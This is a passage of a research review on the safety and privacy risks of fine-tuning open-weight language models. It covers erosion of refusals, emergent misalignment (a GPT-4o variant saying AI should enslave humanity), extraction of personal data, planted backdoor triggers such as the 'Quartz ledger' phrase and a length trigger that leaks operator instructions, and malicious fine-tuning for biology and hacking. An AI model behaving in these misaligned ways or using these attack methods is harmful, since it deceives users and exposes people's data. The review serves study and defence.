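The first term is the straight path, and by the second condition it misses the sensitive directions. The second term is the bend. If the part of Hg in a sensitive direction has size c, the weights drift about ct²/2 in that direction. The damage to safe behaviour grows with the square of the drift. With steepness λ, it is

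½λ(ct²/2)² = λc²t⁴/8

This is the fourth-power law. The example uses λ = 8 and c = 0.1, in arbitrary units. The last column shows an update that points partly in the sensitive direction from the start and does the same damage at time 1.

| Training time | Drift | Damage from a bent path | Damage from a straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

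"Damage" here means how far the model's probabilities for safe answers have shifted, which isn't the same as an attack success rate. Tripling the training time multiplies the damage by 81 on the bent path and by 9 on the straight one, so a check early in training could find almost no change shortly before a large one. The law applies only to the early part of training.

Springer and colleagues tested only part of the theory. They confirmed that small Qwen and Llama models are sensitive mainly to changes in a few directions, and they scored how far each finished update lay in those directions. When they trained all the weights, the score mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones. It showed no clear relation to harm with LoRA, the method most people use to adapt small models. They didn't measure the bend, because computing it for a language model takes too much compute, and they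 didn't plot damage against time to check whether it grows as the fourth power. A high score alone doesn't show that the bend turned an update toward a sensitive direction, because an update that pointed that way from the first step would also get a high score.

The Llama 2 results are hard to explain with a bent path. Most of the safety loss came in the first ten of more than 600 steps, when a bent path should do the least damage, although there could have been a slow start within those ten steps. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) takes a related approach that doesn't need the fourth-power law. It tracks how a model's movement towards dangerous directions adds up during training.

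Springer and colleagues' conclusion that the loss of safety is inevitable follows only where all three conditions hold. When they trained Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on 100 maths problems or on conversation summaries, its average harm score was 1.10 out of 5, compared with 1.11 before training.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Guo and colleagues argue that after training, a model can mostly still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the step that turns this ability into a refusal is broken. They converted the activations after each layer of their adapted Llama model into token probabilities, to see which opening words were most likely at each layer. Words of refusal still grew more likely through the middle and late layers, but words of compliance now rose earlier and reached higher probabilities.

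They then copied activations from the model before harmless training into the model after it, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weak evidence about where the damage began, because the model only rescales that activation and converts it into token probabilities, so the copy would restore almost everything in any case. Copies from earlier layers restored less. This is better evidence, since it suggests that the adapted model's later layers reduced the preference for refusing even when they received the original model's activations.

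Refusals also came back easily. After the model was trained on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate to zero. In one version of the model, starting each reply with "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still had the knowledge behind its refusals. But a similar opening also worked on the pretrained-only Llama 2, which had no safety training, so the opening words alone may be enough to produce refusals.

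Independent evidence supports a gap between recognition and refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmfulness in a model's activations became clearer as the model got further into a harmful answer, at least when researchers read them at special tokens they had inserted. Guo and colleagues' account also fits well with shallow safety training, because it describes which layers produce the change, while shallow safety training describes which words of the answer change. They tested only models of 7 and 8 billion weights, in English, and their training also damaged other abilities, so their results may not apply to gentler adaptation.

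*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that teaching a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can also make it answer harmful ones.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one kind of flawed answer gives harmful answers to ordinary questions on other subjects, whereas a model that has only become less likely to refuse harmful requests still has to receive one before it does harm.

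Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not warn the user. The main results given here are from Nature Asia's Japanese press summary (2026). The adapted model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. When it was asked for philosophical thoughts, its response was that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice.

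The team's control experiments rule out code training in general as the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The educational version had the same kinds of flaws, so the effect depended on whether the answer deceived the person who had asked for it.

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers chose because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. That is still a clear rise from almost nothing, and it is a better guide to how often an ordinary user would see the behaviour.

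Fine-tuning on bad advice can damage a model's safety at least as much as fine-tuning on bad code. Springer and colleagues trained two small models with LoRA on risky financial advice or bad medical advice, then sent them 520 harmful requests. A judge model scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 1.31 |
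| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Training Llama on risky financial advice damaged its safety nearly as much as training it on harmful answers. But this test measures whether a model helps with harmful requests. It doesn't show that a model of this size behaves harmfully when nobody asks it to, which is what made Betley and colleagues' result surprising.

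### Why would one bad habit spread?

The leading explanation is that a general bad tendency is easier to learn than a narrow one. If every training example gives a patient dangerous advice, a model can fit them all by becoming more harmful in general. To stay harmless elsewhere, it would also have to learn to limit the harm to medicine, and nothing in the data rewards that limit. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a second-hand summary of the research, reports that the general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one and survived small disturbances better. Separate training runs also arrived at the same internal representation of the general solution.

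This explains the educational control. If the user wants an example of insecure code, writing one is helpful, so a general tendency to harm users would not help the model fit the training data.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier safety training. Some of Schreiber and Goldstein's results fit this explanation, because models that started out better aligned lost more of that alignment. But two pretrained-only models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, each became misaligned in one of two runs, although they had no dedicated safety training to lose. Erosion therefore can't be the only cause. According to Nature Asia's English summary, it is still unclear how the behaviour spreads.

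### Does it happen in most models?

Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce the effect in twelve open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained each one twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, then had it complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about being betrayed by a friend. A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. To exclude any harm caused by code training in general, the researchers counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one.

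Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both runs. Three other models became misaligned in one run, and the remaining seven, which have 4 to 120 billion weights, did not in either. Training on bad medical advice seems to follow a similar pattern. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which it produced a misalignment rate of about 42% in Qwen3-32B, but 0% to 9% in Qwen3-8B. This is fairly reassuring for an organisation adapting a model with 8 billion weights.

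They also found that in five of the seven runs with misalignment, the model learned at least 90% of the task before misalignment appeared. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and was not yet measurably misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the cause is overtraining. But their full run was a single pass through 5,400 examples, which most practitioners would consider normal or even short, so a company that followed a standard recipe would train well past the safe point without knowing it.

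These rates all depend on how researchers measure misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual rates change with the questions, the judge model and the cut-off score, and can count a loss of ability as misalignment. They tested 8 open-weight models on 13 training datasets and tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with similar overall rates often behaved badly in very different ways. A company therefore can't tell from a single percentage whether its model has started to deceive users or has only become worse at answering.

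### Could ordinary company data cause it?

Company records contain mistakes, but in the data for these experiments, nearly every answer was wrong in the same harmful way. A hospital's letters might include a mistyped dose, an outdated guideline and a diagnosis that later proved wrong. Learning a general tendency to harm patients wouldn't help a model predict such unrelated errors. The errors in Paramkusham's perturbed data made no consistent difference to refusals, which fits this reasoning, but that study didn't test for emergent misalignment.

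*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) is more pessimistic. When 10% of the training answers were incorrect, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o did much worse than the original on both accuracy and safety, and the damage grew quickly as the share of incorrect answers rose. Subtle errors were especially harmful. The paper suggests that avoiding unnecessary fine-tuning may be safest. However, comparing these versions with the original model doesn't separate the effect of the errors from that of fine-tuning itself, and GPT-4o is probably far larger than the models most organisations adapt.

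Mixing ordinary data into harmful training data doesn't reliably prevent misalignment. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) added ordinary conversations to sets of bad financial, medical and sports advice, which reduced misalignment slightly at best. Training on aligned data may not guarantee safety either. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports misalignment after such training, and its before-and-after pattern held for four models and three tasks at every cut-off score tested.

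Fine-tuning a small model on mostly correct records seems unlikely to cause broad misalignment and more likely to make the model stop refusing harmful requests. The risk of broad misalignment is higher when the errors in a company's data are consistent. A model can learn to act against users' interests from sales transcripts in which staff routinely hide a fee, support logs in which they talk customers out of valid refunds, or an archive of code that nobody checked for security holes. Each of these records may look like normal business, and a filter for violent or illegal content would miss them all.

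## Can private data leak out, and can a downloaded model hide faults?

Company records also contain names, phone numbers and diagnoses, which a fine-tuned model may store and later reveal. Even before fine-tuning, the downloaded model may already contain other people's personal data or behaviour that its publisher deliberately hid.

### How a model memorises a record

A model can learn to predict most text from general patterns, such as the usual order of a discharge letter. No pattern predicts a patient's phone number, so the model can lower its loss there only by storing the number. Before training, each digit of a seven-digit number has a probability of about 10%, so the whole number has a probability of about one in ten million. If training raises the probability of each digit to 90% in that context, the probability of the whole number rises to 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The probability of any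 similar number that wasn't in the data stays close to one in ten million.

Each time a model trains on the same record, its weights are pushed the same way again, whether the repeat comes from a duplicate copy or another pass through the data. Three passes through a dataset with ten copies of a record train the model on that record thirty times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes the greater leakage from fine-tuned models than from pretrained ones to this repetition, because fine-tuning datasets are far smaller and trainers often go through them several times.

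Researchers test for two kinds of leak. In extraction, an attacker gets the model to write out the private text. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and works out whether it was in the training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to the record. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a clinic trained a model only on the records of its HIV patients, knowing that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

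### How much an attacker can extract

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, mixed 2,000 emails containing phone numbers with 14,500 others from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. They trained two small models on the mixture with LoRA, then gave each model the text before a phone number and checked whether it completed the number. Llama 3.2 1B completed 33.5% of the numbers that appeared once in the data and 73.6% of those that appeared five times. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the rates were 44.8% and 94.4%, respectively.

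In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) ran a similar test with 800 email addresses and phone numbers and got much lower figures for the same Llama model. The model revealed 16.4% of the items with five copies, 64.4% of those with ten and 94.7% of those with twenty. Both teams used the same LoRA rank and three passes, but Al Sahili and colleagues used a learning rate twenty times higher and much smaller batches, and this stronger training probably explains part of the difference. The Enron emails may also have been in the Llama and Qwen models' pretraining data, and the test has no unadapted model for comparison.

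The number of copies needed before an item leaks varies between models. Gemma-3 1B revealed 7.7% of the items with twenty copies and 61.7% of those with fifty. To check that repetition itself was the cause, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma-2 2B on the same 50 items at different frequencies. It revealed none with one copy, 36% with five and 90% with ten.

Repetition predicts leaks less well in real records than in artificial tests. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. The number of times a name appeared in the summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the models reproduced it. The results may differ because an artificial test repeats the same sentence, while a patient's name appears in many different ones.

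### Attackers who know only a name

These tests give the attacker the exact text before the private detail. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, tried attacks that assume the attacker knows less. They added invented people and personal details to medical questions and answers from Reddit, so no model could have learned these details in pretraining. On average, an invented person appeared in fewer than three conversations. The researchers then trained all the weights of Qwen2.5 7B on the conversations.

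The table shows how often the right detail was among the attacker's best fifty guesses when the attacker knew only the person's name.

| Detail | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Date of birth | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The unadapted model could already guess some addresses because people often build them from their names, so fine-tuning exposed about 8 more addresses per 100 people. An attacker would still have to find the right one among fifty. The leak is real but much smaller than the Enron figures suggest.

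The risk may be smaller still when personal details appear only in the model's input. For example, a company might train a model to read a letter and return a diagnosis code, so that no answer contains a name. Szep and colleagues tested tasks of this kind. They gave Llama 3.2 1B the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter. The model completed 25 names before training and 91 after. Each total covered only 15 different names, so training made the model repeat a few names more often but did not increase the number of different names it exposed.

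### Size, training method and membership

A small model may leak less. In a test by Furukawa and Oprea, the attacker had a summary of a person's symptoms and five guesses at their email address. Fine-tuning lowered the share of addresses found by 0.6 percentage points for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, but raised it by 4.8 points for the 7-billion one and 13.8 points for the 14-billion one. Szep and colleagues found no such trend. Given the first letter, Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights completed more names after fine-tuning, but the one with 8 billion completed fewer, down from 83 to 48. Szep and colleagues used QLoRA on names that appeared only in the input, while Furukawa and Oprea trained every weight on answers that contained the private details.

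LoRA gives only limited protection. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked adapted versions of Pythia 1B. They scored each attack by how often it ranked a random training record above a random record not used in training, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. On data unlike the pretraining text, their strongest attack averaged 1.00 against full fine-tuning and 0.93 against LoRA. On data resembling the pretraining text, it scored 1.00 against both. That attack needs a second model trained on similar private data, which few outsiders could build.

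A smaller LoRA rank doesn't clearly solve the problem either. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that memorisation rises with rank and then levels off. When Szep and colleagues raised the rank eightfold, names leaked the same number of times but belonged to more people.

A membership test's score is also a poor guide to what an attacker can extract. Noor and colleagues checked whether one leading test could predict which training records their models would reveal, and it scored 0.54, barely better than chance. A company that wants to know whether its model will reveal phone numbers therefore has to try extracting them from the model.

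### Personal data and lost refusals

Personal data may also make the loss of refusals worse. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking service's customer support. One version of the data left out personal details, another included them, and a third included them but swapped the speakers' roles. They tested the models on the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and on philosophical questions.

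Firm refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits on average, and the fall was worst when the training data contained personal details. In those versions, more than 10% of replies were harmful and also leaked personal details. Some models also gave out identifiers when asked philosophical questions, so data can leak without an attacker. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks somewhat but didn't reliably restore refusals.

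Choudhari and Singh conclude that removing personal data is a safety measure as well as a legal duty. The leaks alone justify removing it. The evidence that removing it also protects refusals is weaker, because training on support messages damaged refusals across the models, and personal data added to the damage. It is also unclear why a customer's name should affect refusals, though messages with real details may teach a model to be more specific and forthcoming.

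### Removing data and limiting access

Automatic tools can find and mask personal details before training, but they miss some details and mask some text that isn't personal. Furukawa and Oprea used Presidio, a popular open-source tool from Microsoft. It left nearly half of the location mentions unmasked and mistook some medication quantities for dates of birth. The model trained on the masked text also learned to write placeholders. When a task, such as writing an email to a doctor, required personal details that the user had supplied, only 64.3% of the model's medical replies and 84.8% of its legal ones were free of placeholders. Standard measures of text quality hardly changed, so they would not have shown this problem.

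Newer tools do better on standard tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that its Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal details in one benchmark, and that 94% of what it flagged was in fact personal. A 2% miss rate would still leave 2,000 details in a dataset of 100,000. OpenAI also found that the filter improved greatly after a little training on a new kind of document, so a hospital should test it on its own letters, with the personal details marked by hand.

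Removing duplicates helps protect items that would otherwise appear ten or fifty times. It can't protect items that appear only once, such as the phone numbers that Al Sahili and colleagues extracted. A search for identical records will also miss a patient whose name appears in twenty different letters.

Limits on access make attacks harder. Al Sahili and colleagues could usually tell correct phone numbers from wrong ones by the probability the model gave them (a score of about 0.91, where 0.5 is chance), so hiding the probabilities deprives attackers of a useful check. Showing only some of them isn't enough to prevent leaks. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose interface reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. They found 13.2% of email addresses within fifty guesses from a name alone, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning. An organisation that publishes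 its adapted weights can't impose these limits.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the finished model. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible results. The training is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

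A smaller privacy budget, ε, means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose an attacker has to guess whether a record was in the data, and both answers are equally likely. If δ is negligible, the attacker can be right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 99.3% for ε = 5. A budget of 5 therefore guarantees very little by itself, though measured protection is often much better than the guarantee.

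The usual method limits each example's gradient to a maximum length, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise to the total. Clipping alone is unreliable. In tests by Noor and colleagues, it kept extraction from Llama 3.2 1B near zero when the training data held ten copies of an item, but every item was extracted at fifty copies. With noise added and ε = 5, none of 9,600 attempts on four models succeeded. However, the formal guarantee covers only one record, and for fifty copies the bound grows to ε = 250, which offers no protection. The test results therefore don't rule out success by better attacks.

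Accuracy fell sharply. The table shows the results for sorting news by topic and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing scores about 33% on the second task.

| Model | News, ordinary training | News, ε = 5 | Sentences, ordinary training | Sentences, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
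| Gemma-3 1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes for private and ordinary training. Private training often needs larger batches, higher learning rates and more passes, so the private models might have been more accurate with better settings. They may have leaked nothing partly because they had learned less.

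In other tests, the drop in performance varied widely with the data. With ε = 6, Szep and colleagues' score for planning follow-up care from discharge summaries fell from 71.5 to 69.9, but their score for extracting facts from pathology reports fell from 86.2 to 55.1. There were about a tenth as many pathology reports as discharge summaries, and noise does more harm when there are fewer examples to average it out.

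Differentially private training can also make a model less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues trained the 6-billion-weight GPT-J on Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining data ended, then had it write articles on the same topics. For articles about AI, 32.9% of its claims were correct before this training and 37.7% after ordinary training. After private training, 31.6% were correct with ε = 8 and 33.8% with a looser budget of ε = 16. The researchers found that private training spreads probability over more tokens, which makes wrong ones more likely.

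Fine-tuning on private data sometimes adds a privacy risk without improving the model. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), the unadapted Qwen3 0.6B scored higher on all four medical tests than either its ordinary or its privately fine-tuned version, both trained on clinical notes.

Some attack scores appear higher than the privacy guarantee allows. At ε = 0.1, Marek and colleagues report an average membership score of 0.75 for full fine-tuning on familiar data. A privacy budget that small allows at most about 0.53 for randomly chosen records. Either the attack detected some other difference between the two groups of records, or the training didn't meet its stated budget. A simpler attack on the same models scored 0.51.

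Preference training is a less demanding alternative. Szep and colleagues trained models to prefer text with the names masked. For Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the number of names leaked in repeated sampling from 226 to 14 and lowered the task score from 73.9 to 70.1. With differential privacy, the model leaked 264 names. Preference training teaches a model not to write names, but they may remain in the weights, where a more determined attacker could find them.

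### Keeping records in a retrieval store

With retrieval, a program can check who is asking before any document reaches the model. For example, a nurse's question would retrieve notes only from that nurse's own ward. Fine-tuning doesn't allow this check, because every user gets the same weights, which contain traces of every record used in training.

The check has to happen before data enters the prompt, because a model may repeat anything in the prompt. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that Llama 2 chat models were more likely to repeat personal details from earlier in a conversation when the prompt contained examples of such leaks. Telling a model to keep something confidential is therefore a weak safeguard.

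An assistant that retrieves documents can also accidentally copy one person's details into another's file. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a government agency's technical support assistant, which drafts database corrections from similar past cases. It sometimes copied an earlier person's identifiers into a new draft. After the developers masked the stored cases, the assistant wrote templates with blanks instead, and it passed 23 of 27 checks, up from 20. The gain and the test were both small, but the result shows that masking can improve the drafts as well as protect privacy.

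Facts about particular people are safer in a retrieval store with working permissions than in fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning is better suited to style, format and skills, which a model can learn from masked examples.

### What comes with the starting model

Careful handling of a company's own records does not protect data the starting model has already memorised. *Decomposed Trust* found that fine-tuning Llama 2 had no consistent effect on how much of the model's original training data leaked, and sometimes increased the leakage. An older study, *The Janus Interface* (2023), showed that a little fine-tuning can bring back personal data from pretraining. The share of Enron email addresses recovered rose from 15.5% to 30.6% as the number of training examples went from one to ten.

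An organisation usually can't check what its starting model contains, since most developers don't disclose their pretraining data. Marek and colleagues point out that this also weakens differential privacy during adaptation, because the guarantee doesn't cover a record already in the pretraining data.

Opinions and habits can also survive fine-tuning. Thomson Reuters needed a separate training stage to change how Qwen answered contested political questions. Discharge letters never raise such questions, so training on them doesn't teach a model to answer them differently. Similarly, a model that learned insecure coding habits from poor examples may keep them after months of training on contracts. A company that uses the model to write code or summarise the news should test for these faults directly.

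### Planted triggers

A publisher can also hide a fault on purpose by planting a trigger, or backdoor, which is a feature of the prompt that switches on behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a model is trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, the question starts with the phrase "Quartz ledger" and the desired answer agrees with the user. If a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the finished model normally answers Lima, but it agrees with the user when the question starts with that phrase.

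A successful trigger works almost every time and leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, at about 88% in this example. Testers would have to guess the phrase to find it, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token phrases.

A trigger can be the length of the input rather than a phrase. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a length trigger made the model reveal the confidential instructions its operator had given it. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the trigger still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model without a trigger, so a company checking only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

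Harmless fine-tuning therefore weakens a trigger without reliably removing it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning reduced triggered behaviour more than any other stage, but some remained even after reinforcement learning. The paper explains this by comparing gradients in the same way He and colleagues did for harmful examples. If the gradients of the company's task and the hidden behaviour point in similar directions, harmless training strengthens the trigger.

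Looking inside the model may work better than testing prompts for finding a backdoor trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* argues that the trigger can show up in the weights themselves. Narrow fine-tuning also leaves readable traces in how a model's activations differ before and after training. Comparing activations requires a copy of the model from before the tampering. A company has one if a stranger altered a well-known release, but not if the original developer planted the trigger before publishing anything.

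A dishonest publisher could also prepare a model so that it later reveals the private data a customer trains it on. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that extracts training data the attacker has never seen. In one example, it recovered a social security number even after training with differential privacy. The attack can't extract personal details that never enter the training data, which is another reason to keep them in a separate store.

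## Does adaptation make open models more useful for causing harm?

Someone could also use an adapted model to harm people outside the organisation, for example by planning an attack or writing malware. The model would have to answer the request, and its answer would have to be good enough to help.

Adaptation can affect both a model's refusals and its capabilities. When training weakens refusals, which often happens by accident, the model gives out harmful information it already contained. For example, a hospital's model that has lost its refusals contains no more information about explosives than the model the hospital downloaded. When the training data includes hazardous knowledge or practice in a dangerous skill, the model may become able to help with harmful tasks that the original model couldn't.

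Training a model to answer harmful requests can also make it much less capable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained open models this way and then tested their general knowledge and reasoning. The version of Qwen3-8B with the highest harm score had fallen from 59% to 18% accuracy on this test, so many of its answers to dangerous questions are probably wrong. The team therefore counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its original accuracy.

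### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US government report, counts a risk of open models as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from each of three alternatives: closed models, other technology such as search engines, and open models that are already public.

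If v(x) stands for how much a tool x helps an attacker, and A is the set of tools the attacker already has, the marginal risk of a new model m is

max(0, v(m) − max v(a)), taken over all a in A

For a company's adapted model, the argument has three steps:

1. An attacker can already download a capable model that doesn't refuse.
2. Training on ordinary company data doesn't make the adapted model more useful to the attacker than that one.
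3. The adapted model therefore adds danger only through hazardous private data, connected tools, or access for insiders and customers who wouldn't otherwise use such a model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Some open models refuse very little even as released. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can design biological mutations that could be misused. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8 Max and two DeepSeek models refused none of its 90 test cases, while Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 refused 87. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on dangerous biology questions. The most cautious model refused almost all of them, and no open-weight model refused nearly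 as many.

A specialised small model might be the best one available to someone who wants to work offline on a laptop, because the strongest open models are too big for most people to run. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. But small models without refusals are easy to find too, and anyone can rent time on a large model cheaply. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that a long simulated cyberattack, using 100 million tokens, would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Renting leaves a record with the provider, so a small offline model still has some advantage for an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

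Another objection is that small marginal risks add up. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, each two points more useful to attackers than the last. Each release has a marginal risk of only two points, but together they add twenty. NTIA also warns that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to distribute another. This objection applies mainly to developers who publish the most capable models, and less to a company whose private model is weaker than what anyone can download.

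### OpenAI's worst-case test

The second step depends on how much dangerous skill further training can add. OpenAI tested this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

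The team first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its biology skills while giving it access to a web browser, and separately used reinforcement learning to improve its hacking skills.

For biology, they compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

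| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

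Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On the long-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model exceeded the human experts' score of about 20%. On finding errors in protocols, the altered model scored below the experts' 54% even after training aimed at that weakness.

The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals for training to remove. Browsing rarely helped with the tests. After training on 264 hacking puzzles, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The altered model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early, and hacking practice didn't fix these general weaknesses.

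The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered versions did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. The company was judging a product it wanted to release, and it used harmless substitutes for most of the dangerous tasks. Its training data was fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, so a better-equipped attacker might get further. However, the team didn't train the rival open models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

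The study is still unusually thorough. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. The study's results support the second step of the marginal-risk argument. If OpenAI's specialists could add little hacking skill to gpt-oss on purpose, a law firm is unlikely to add any by training on contracts. But gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and a weaker starting model has more room to improve.

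### Stronger open models since then

The open models of 2026 are much better at hacking. The UK institute AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times overcame the refusal.

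In July 2026, Moonshot AI launched a stronger model, Kimi K3. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested it by having it attack a simulated company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%.

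The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones because it had a route built in for the attacker, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the program runs, the most serious outcome. The best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack* confirms that Moonshot has since released the weights.

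Neither evaluation included malicious fine-tuning, so the effect of OpenAI-style training on a model as strong as Kimi K3 is unknown. AISI also says its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly. The rise of strong open models lowers the marginal risk from an organisation's adapted 8-billion-weight model, because attackers have even less reason to want it, but the total danger from open models has gone up.

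### Models for security work

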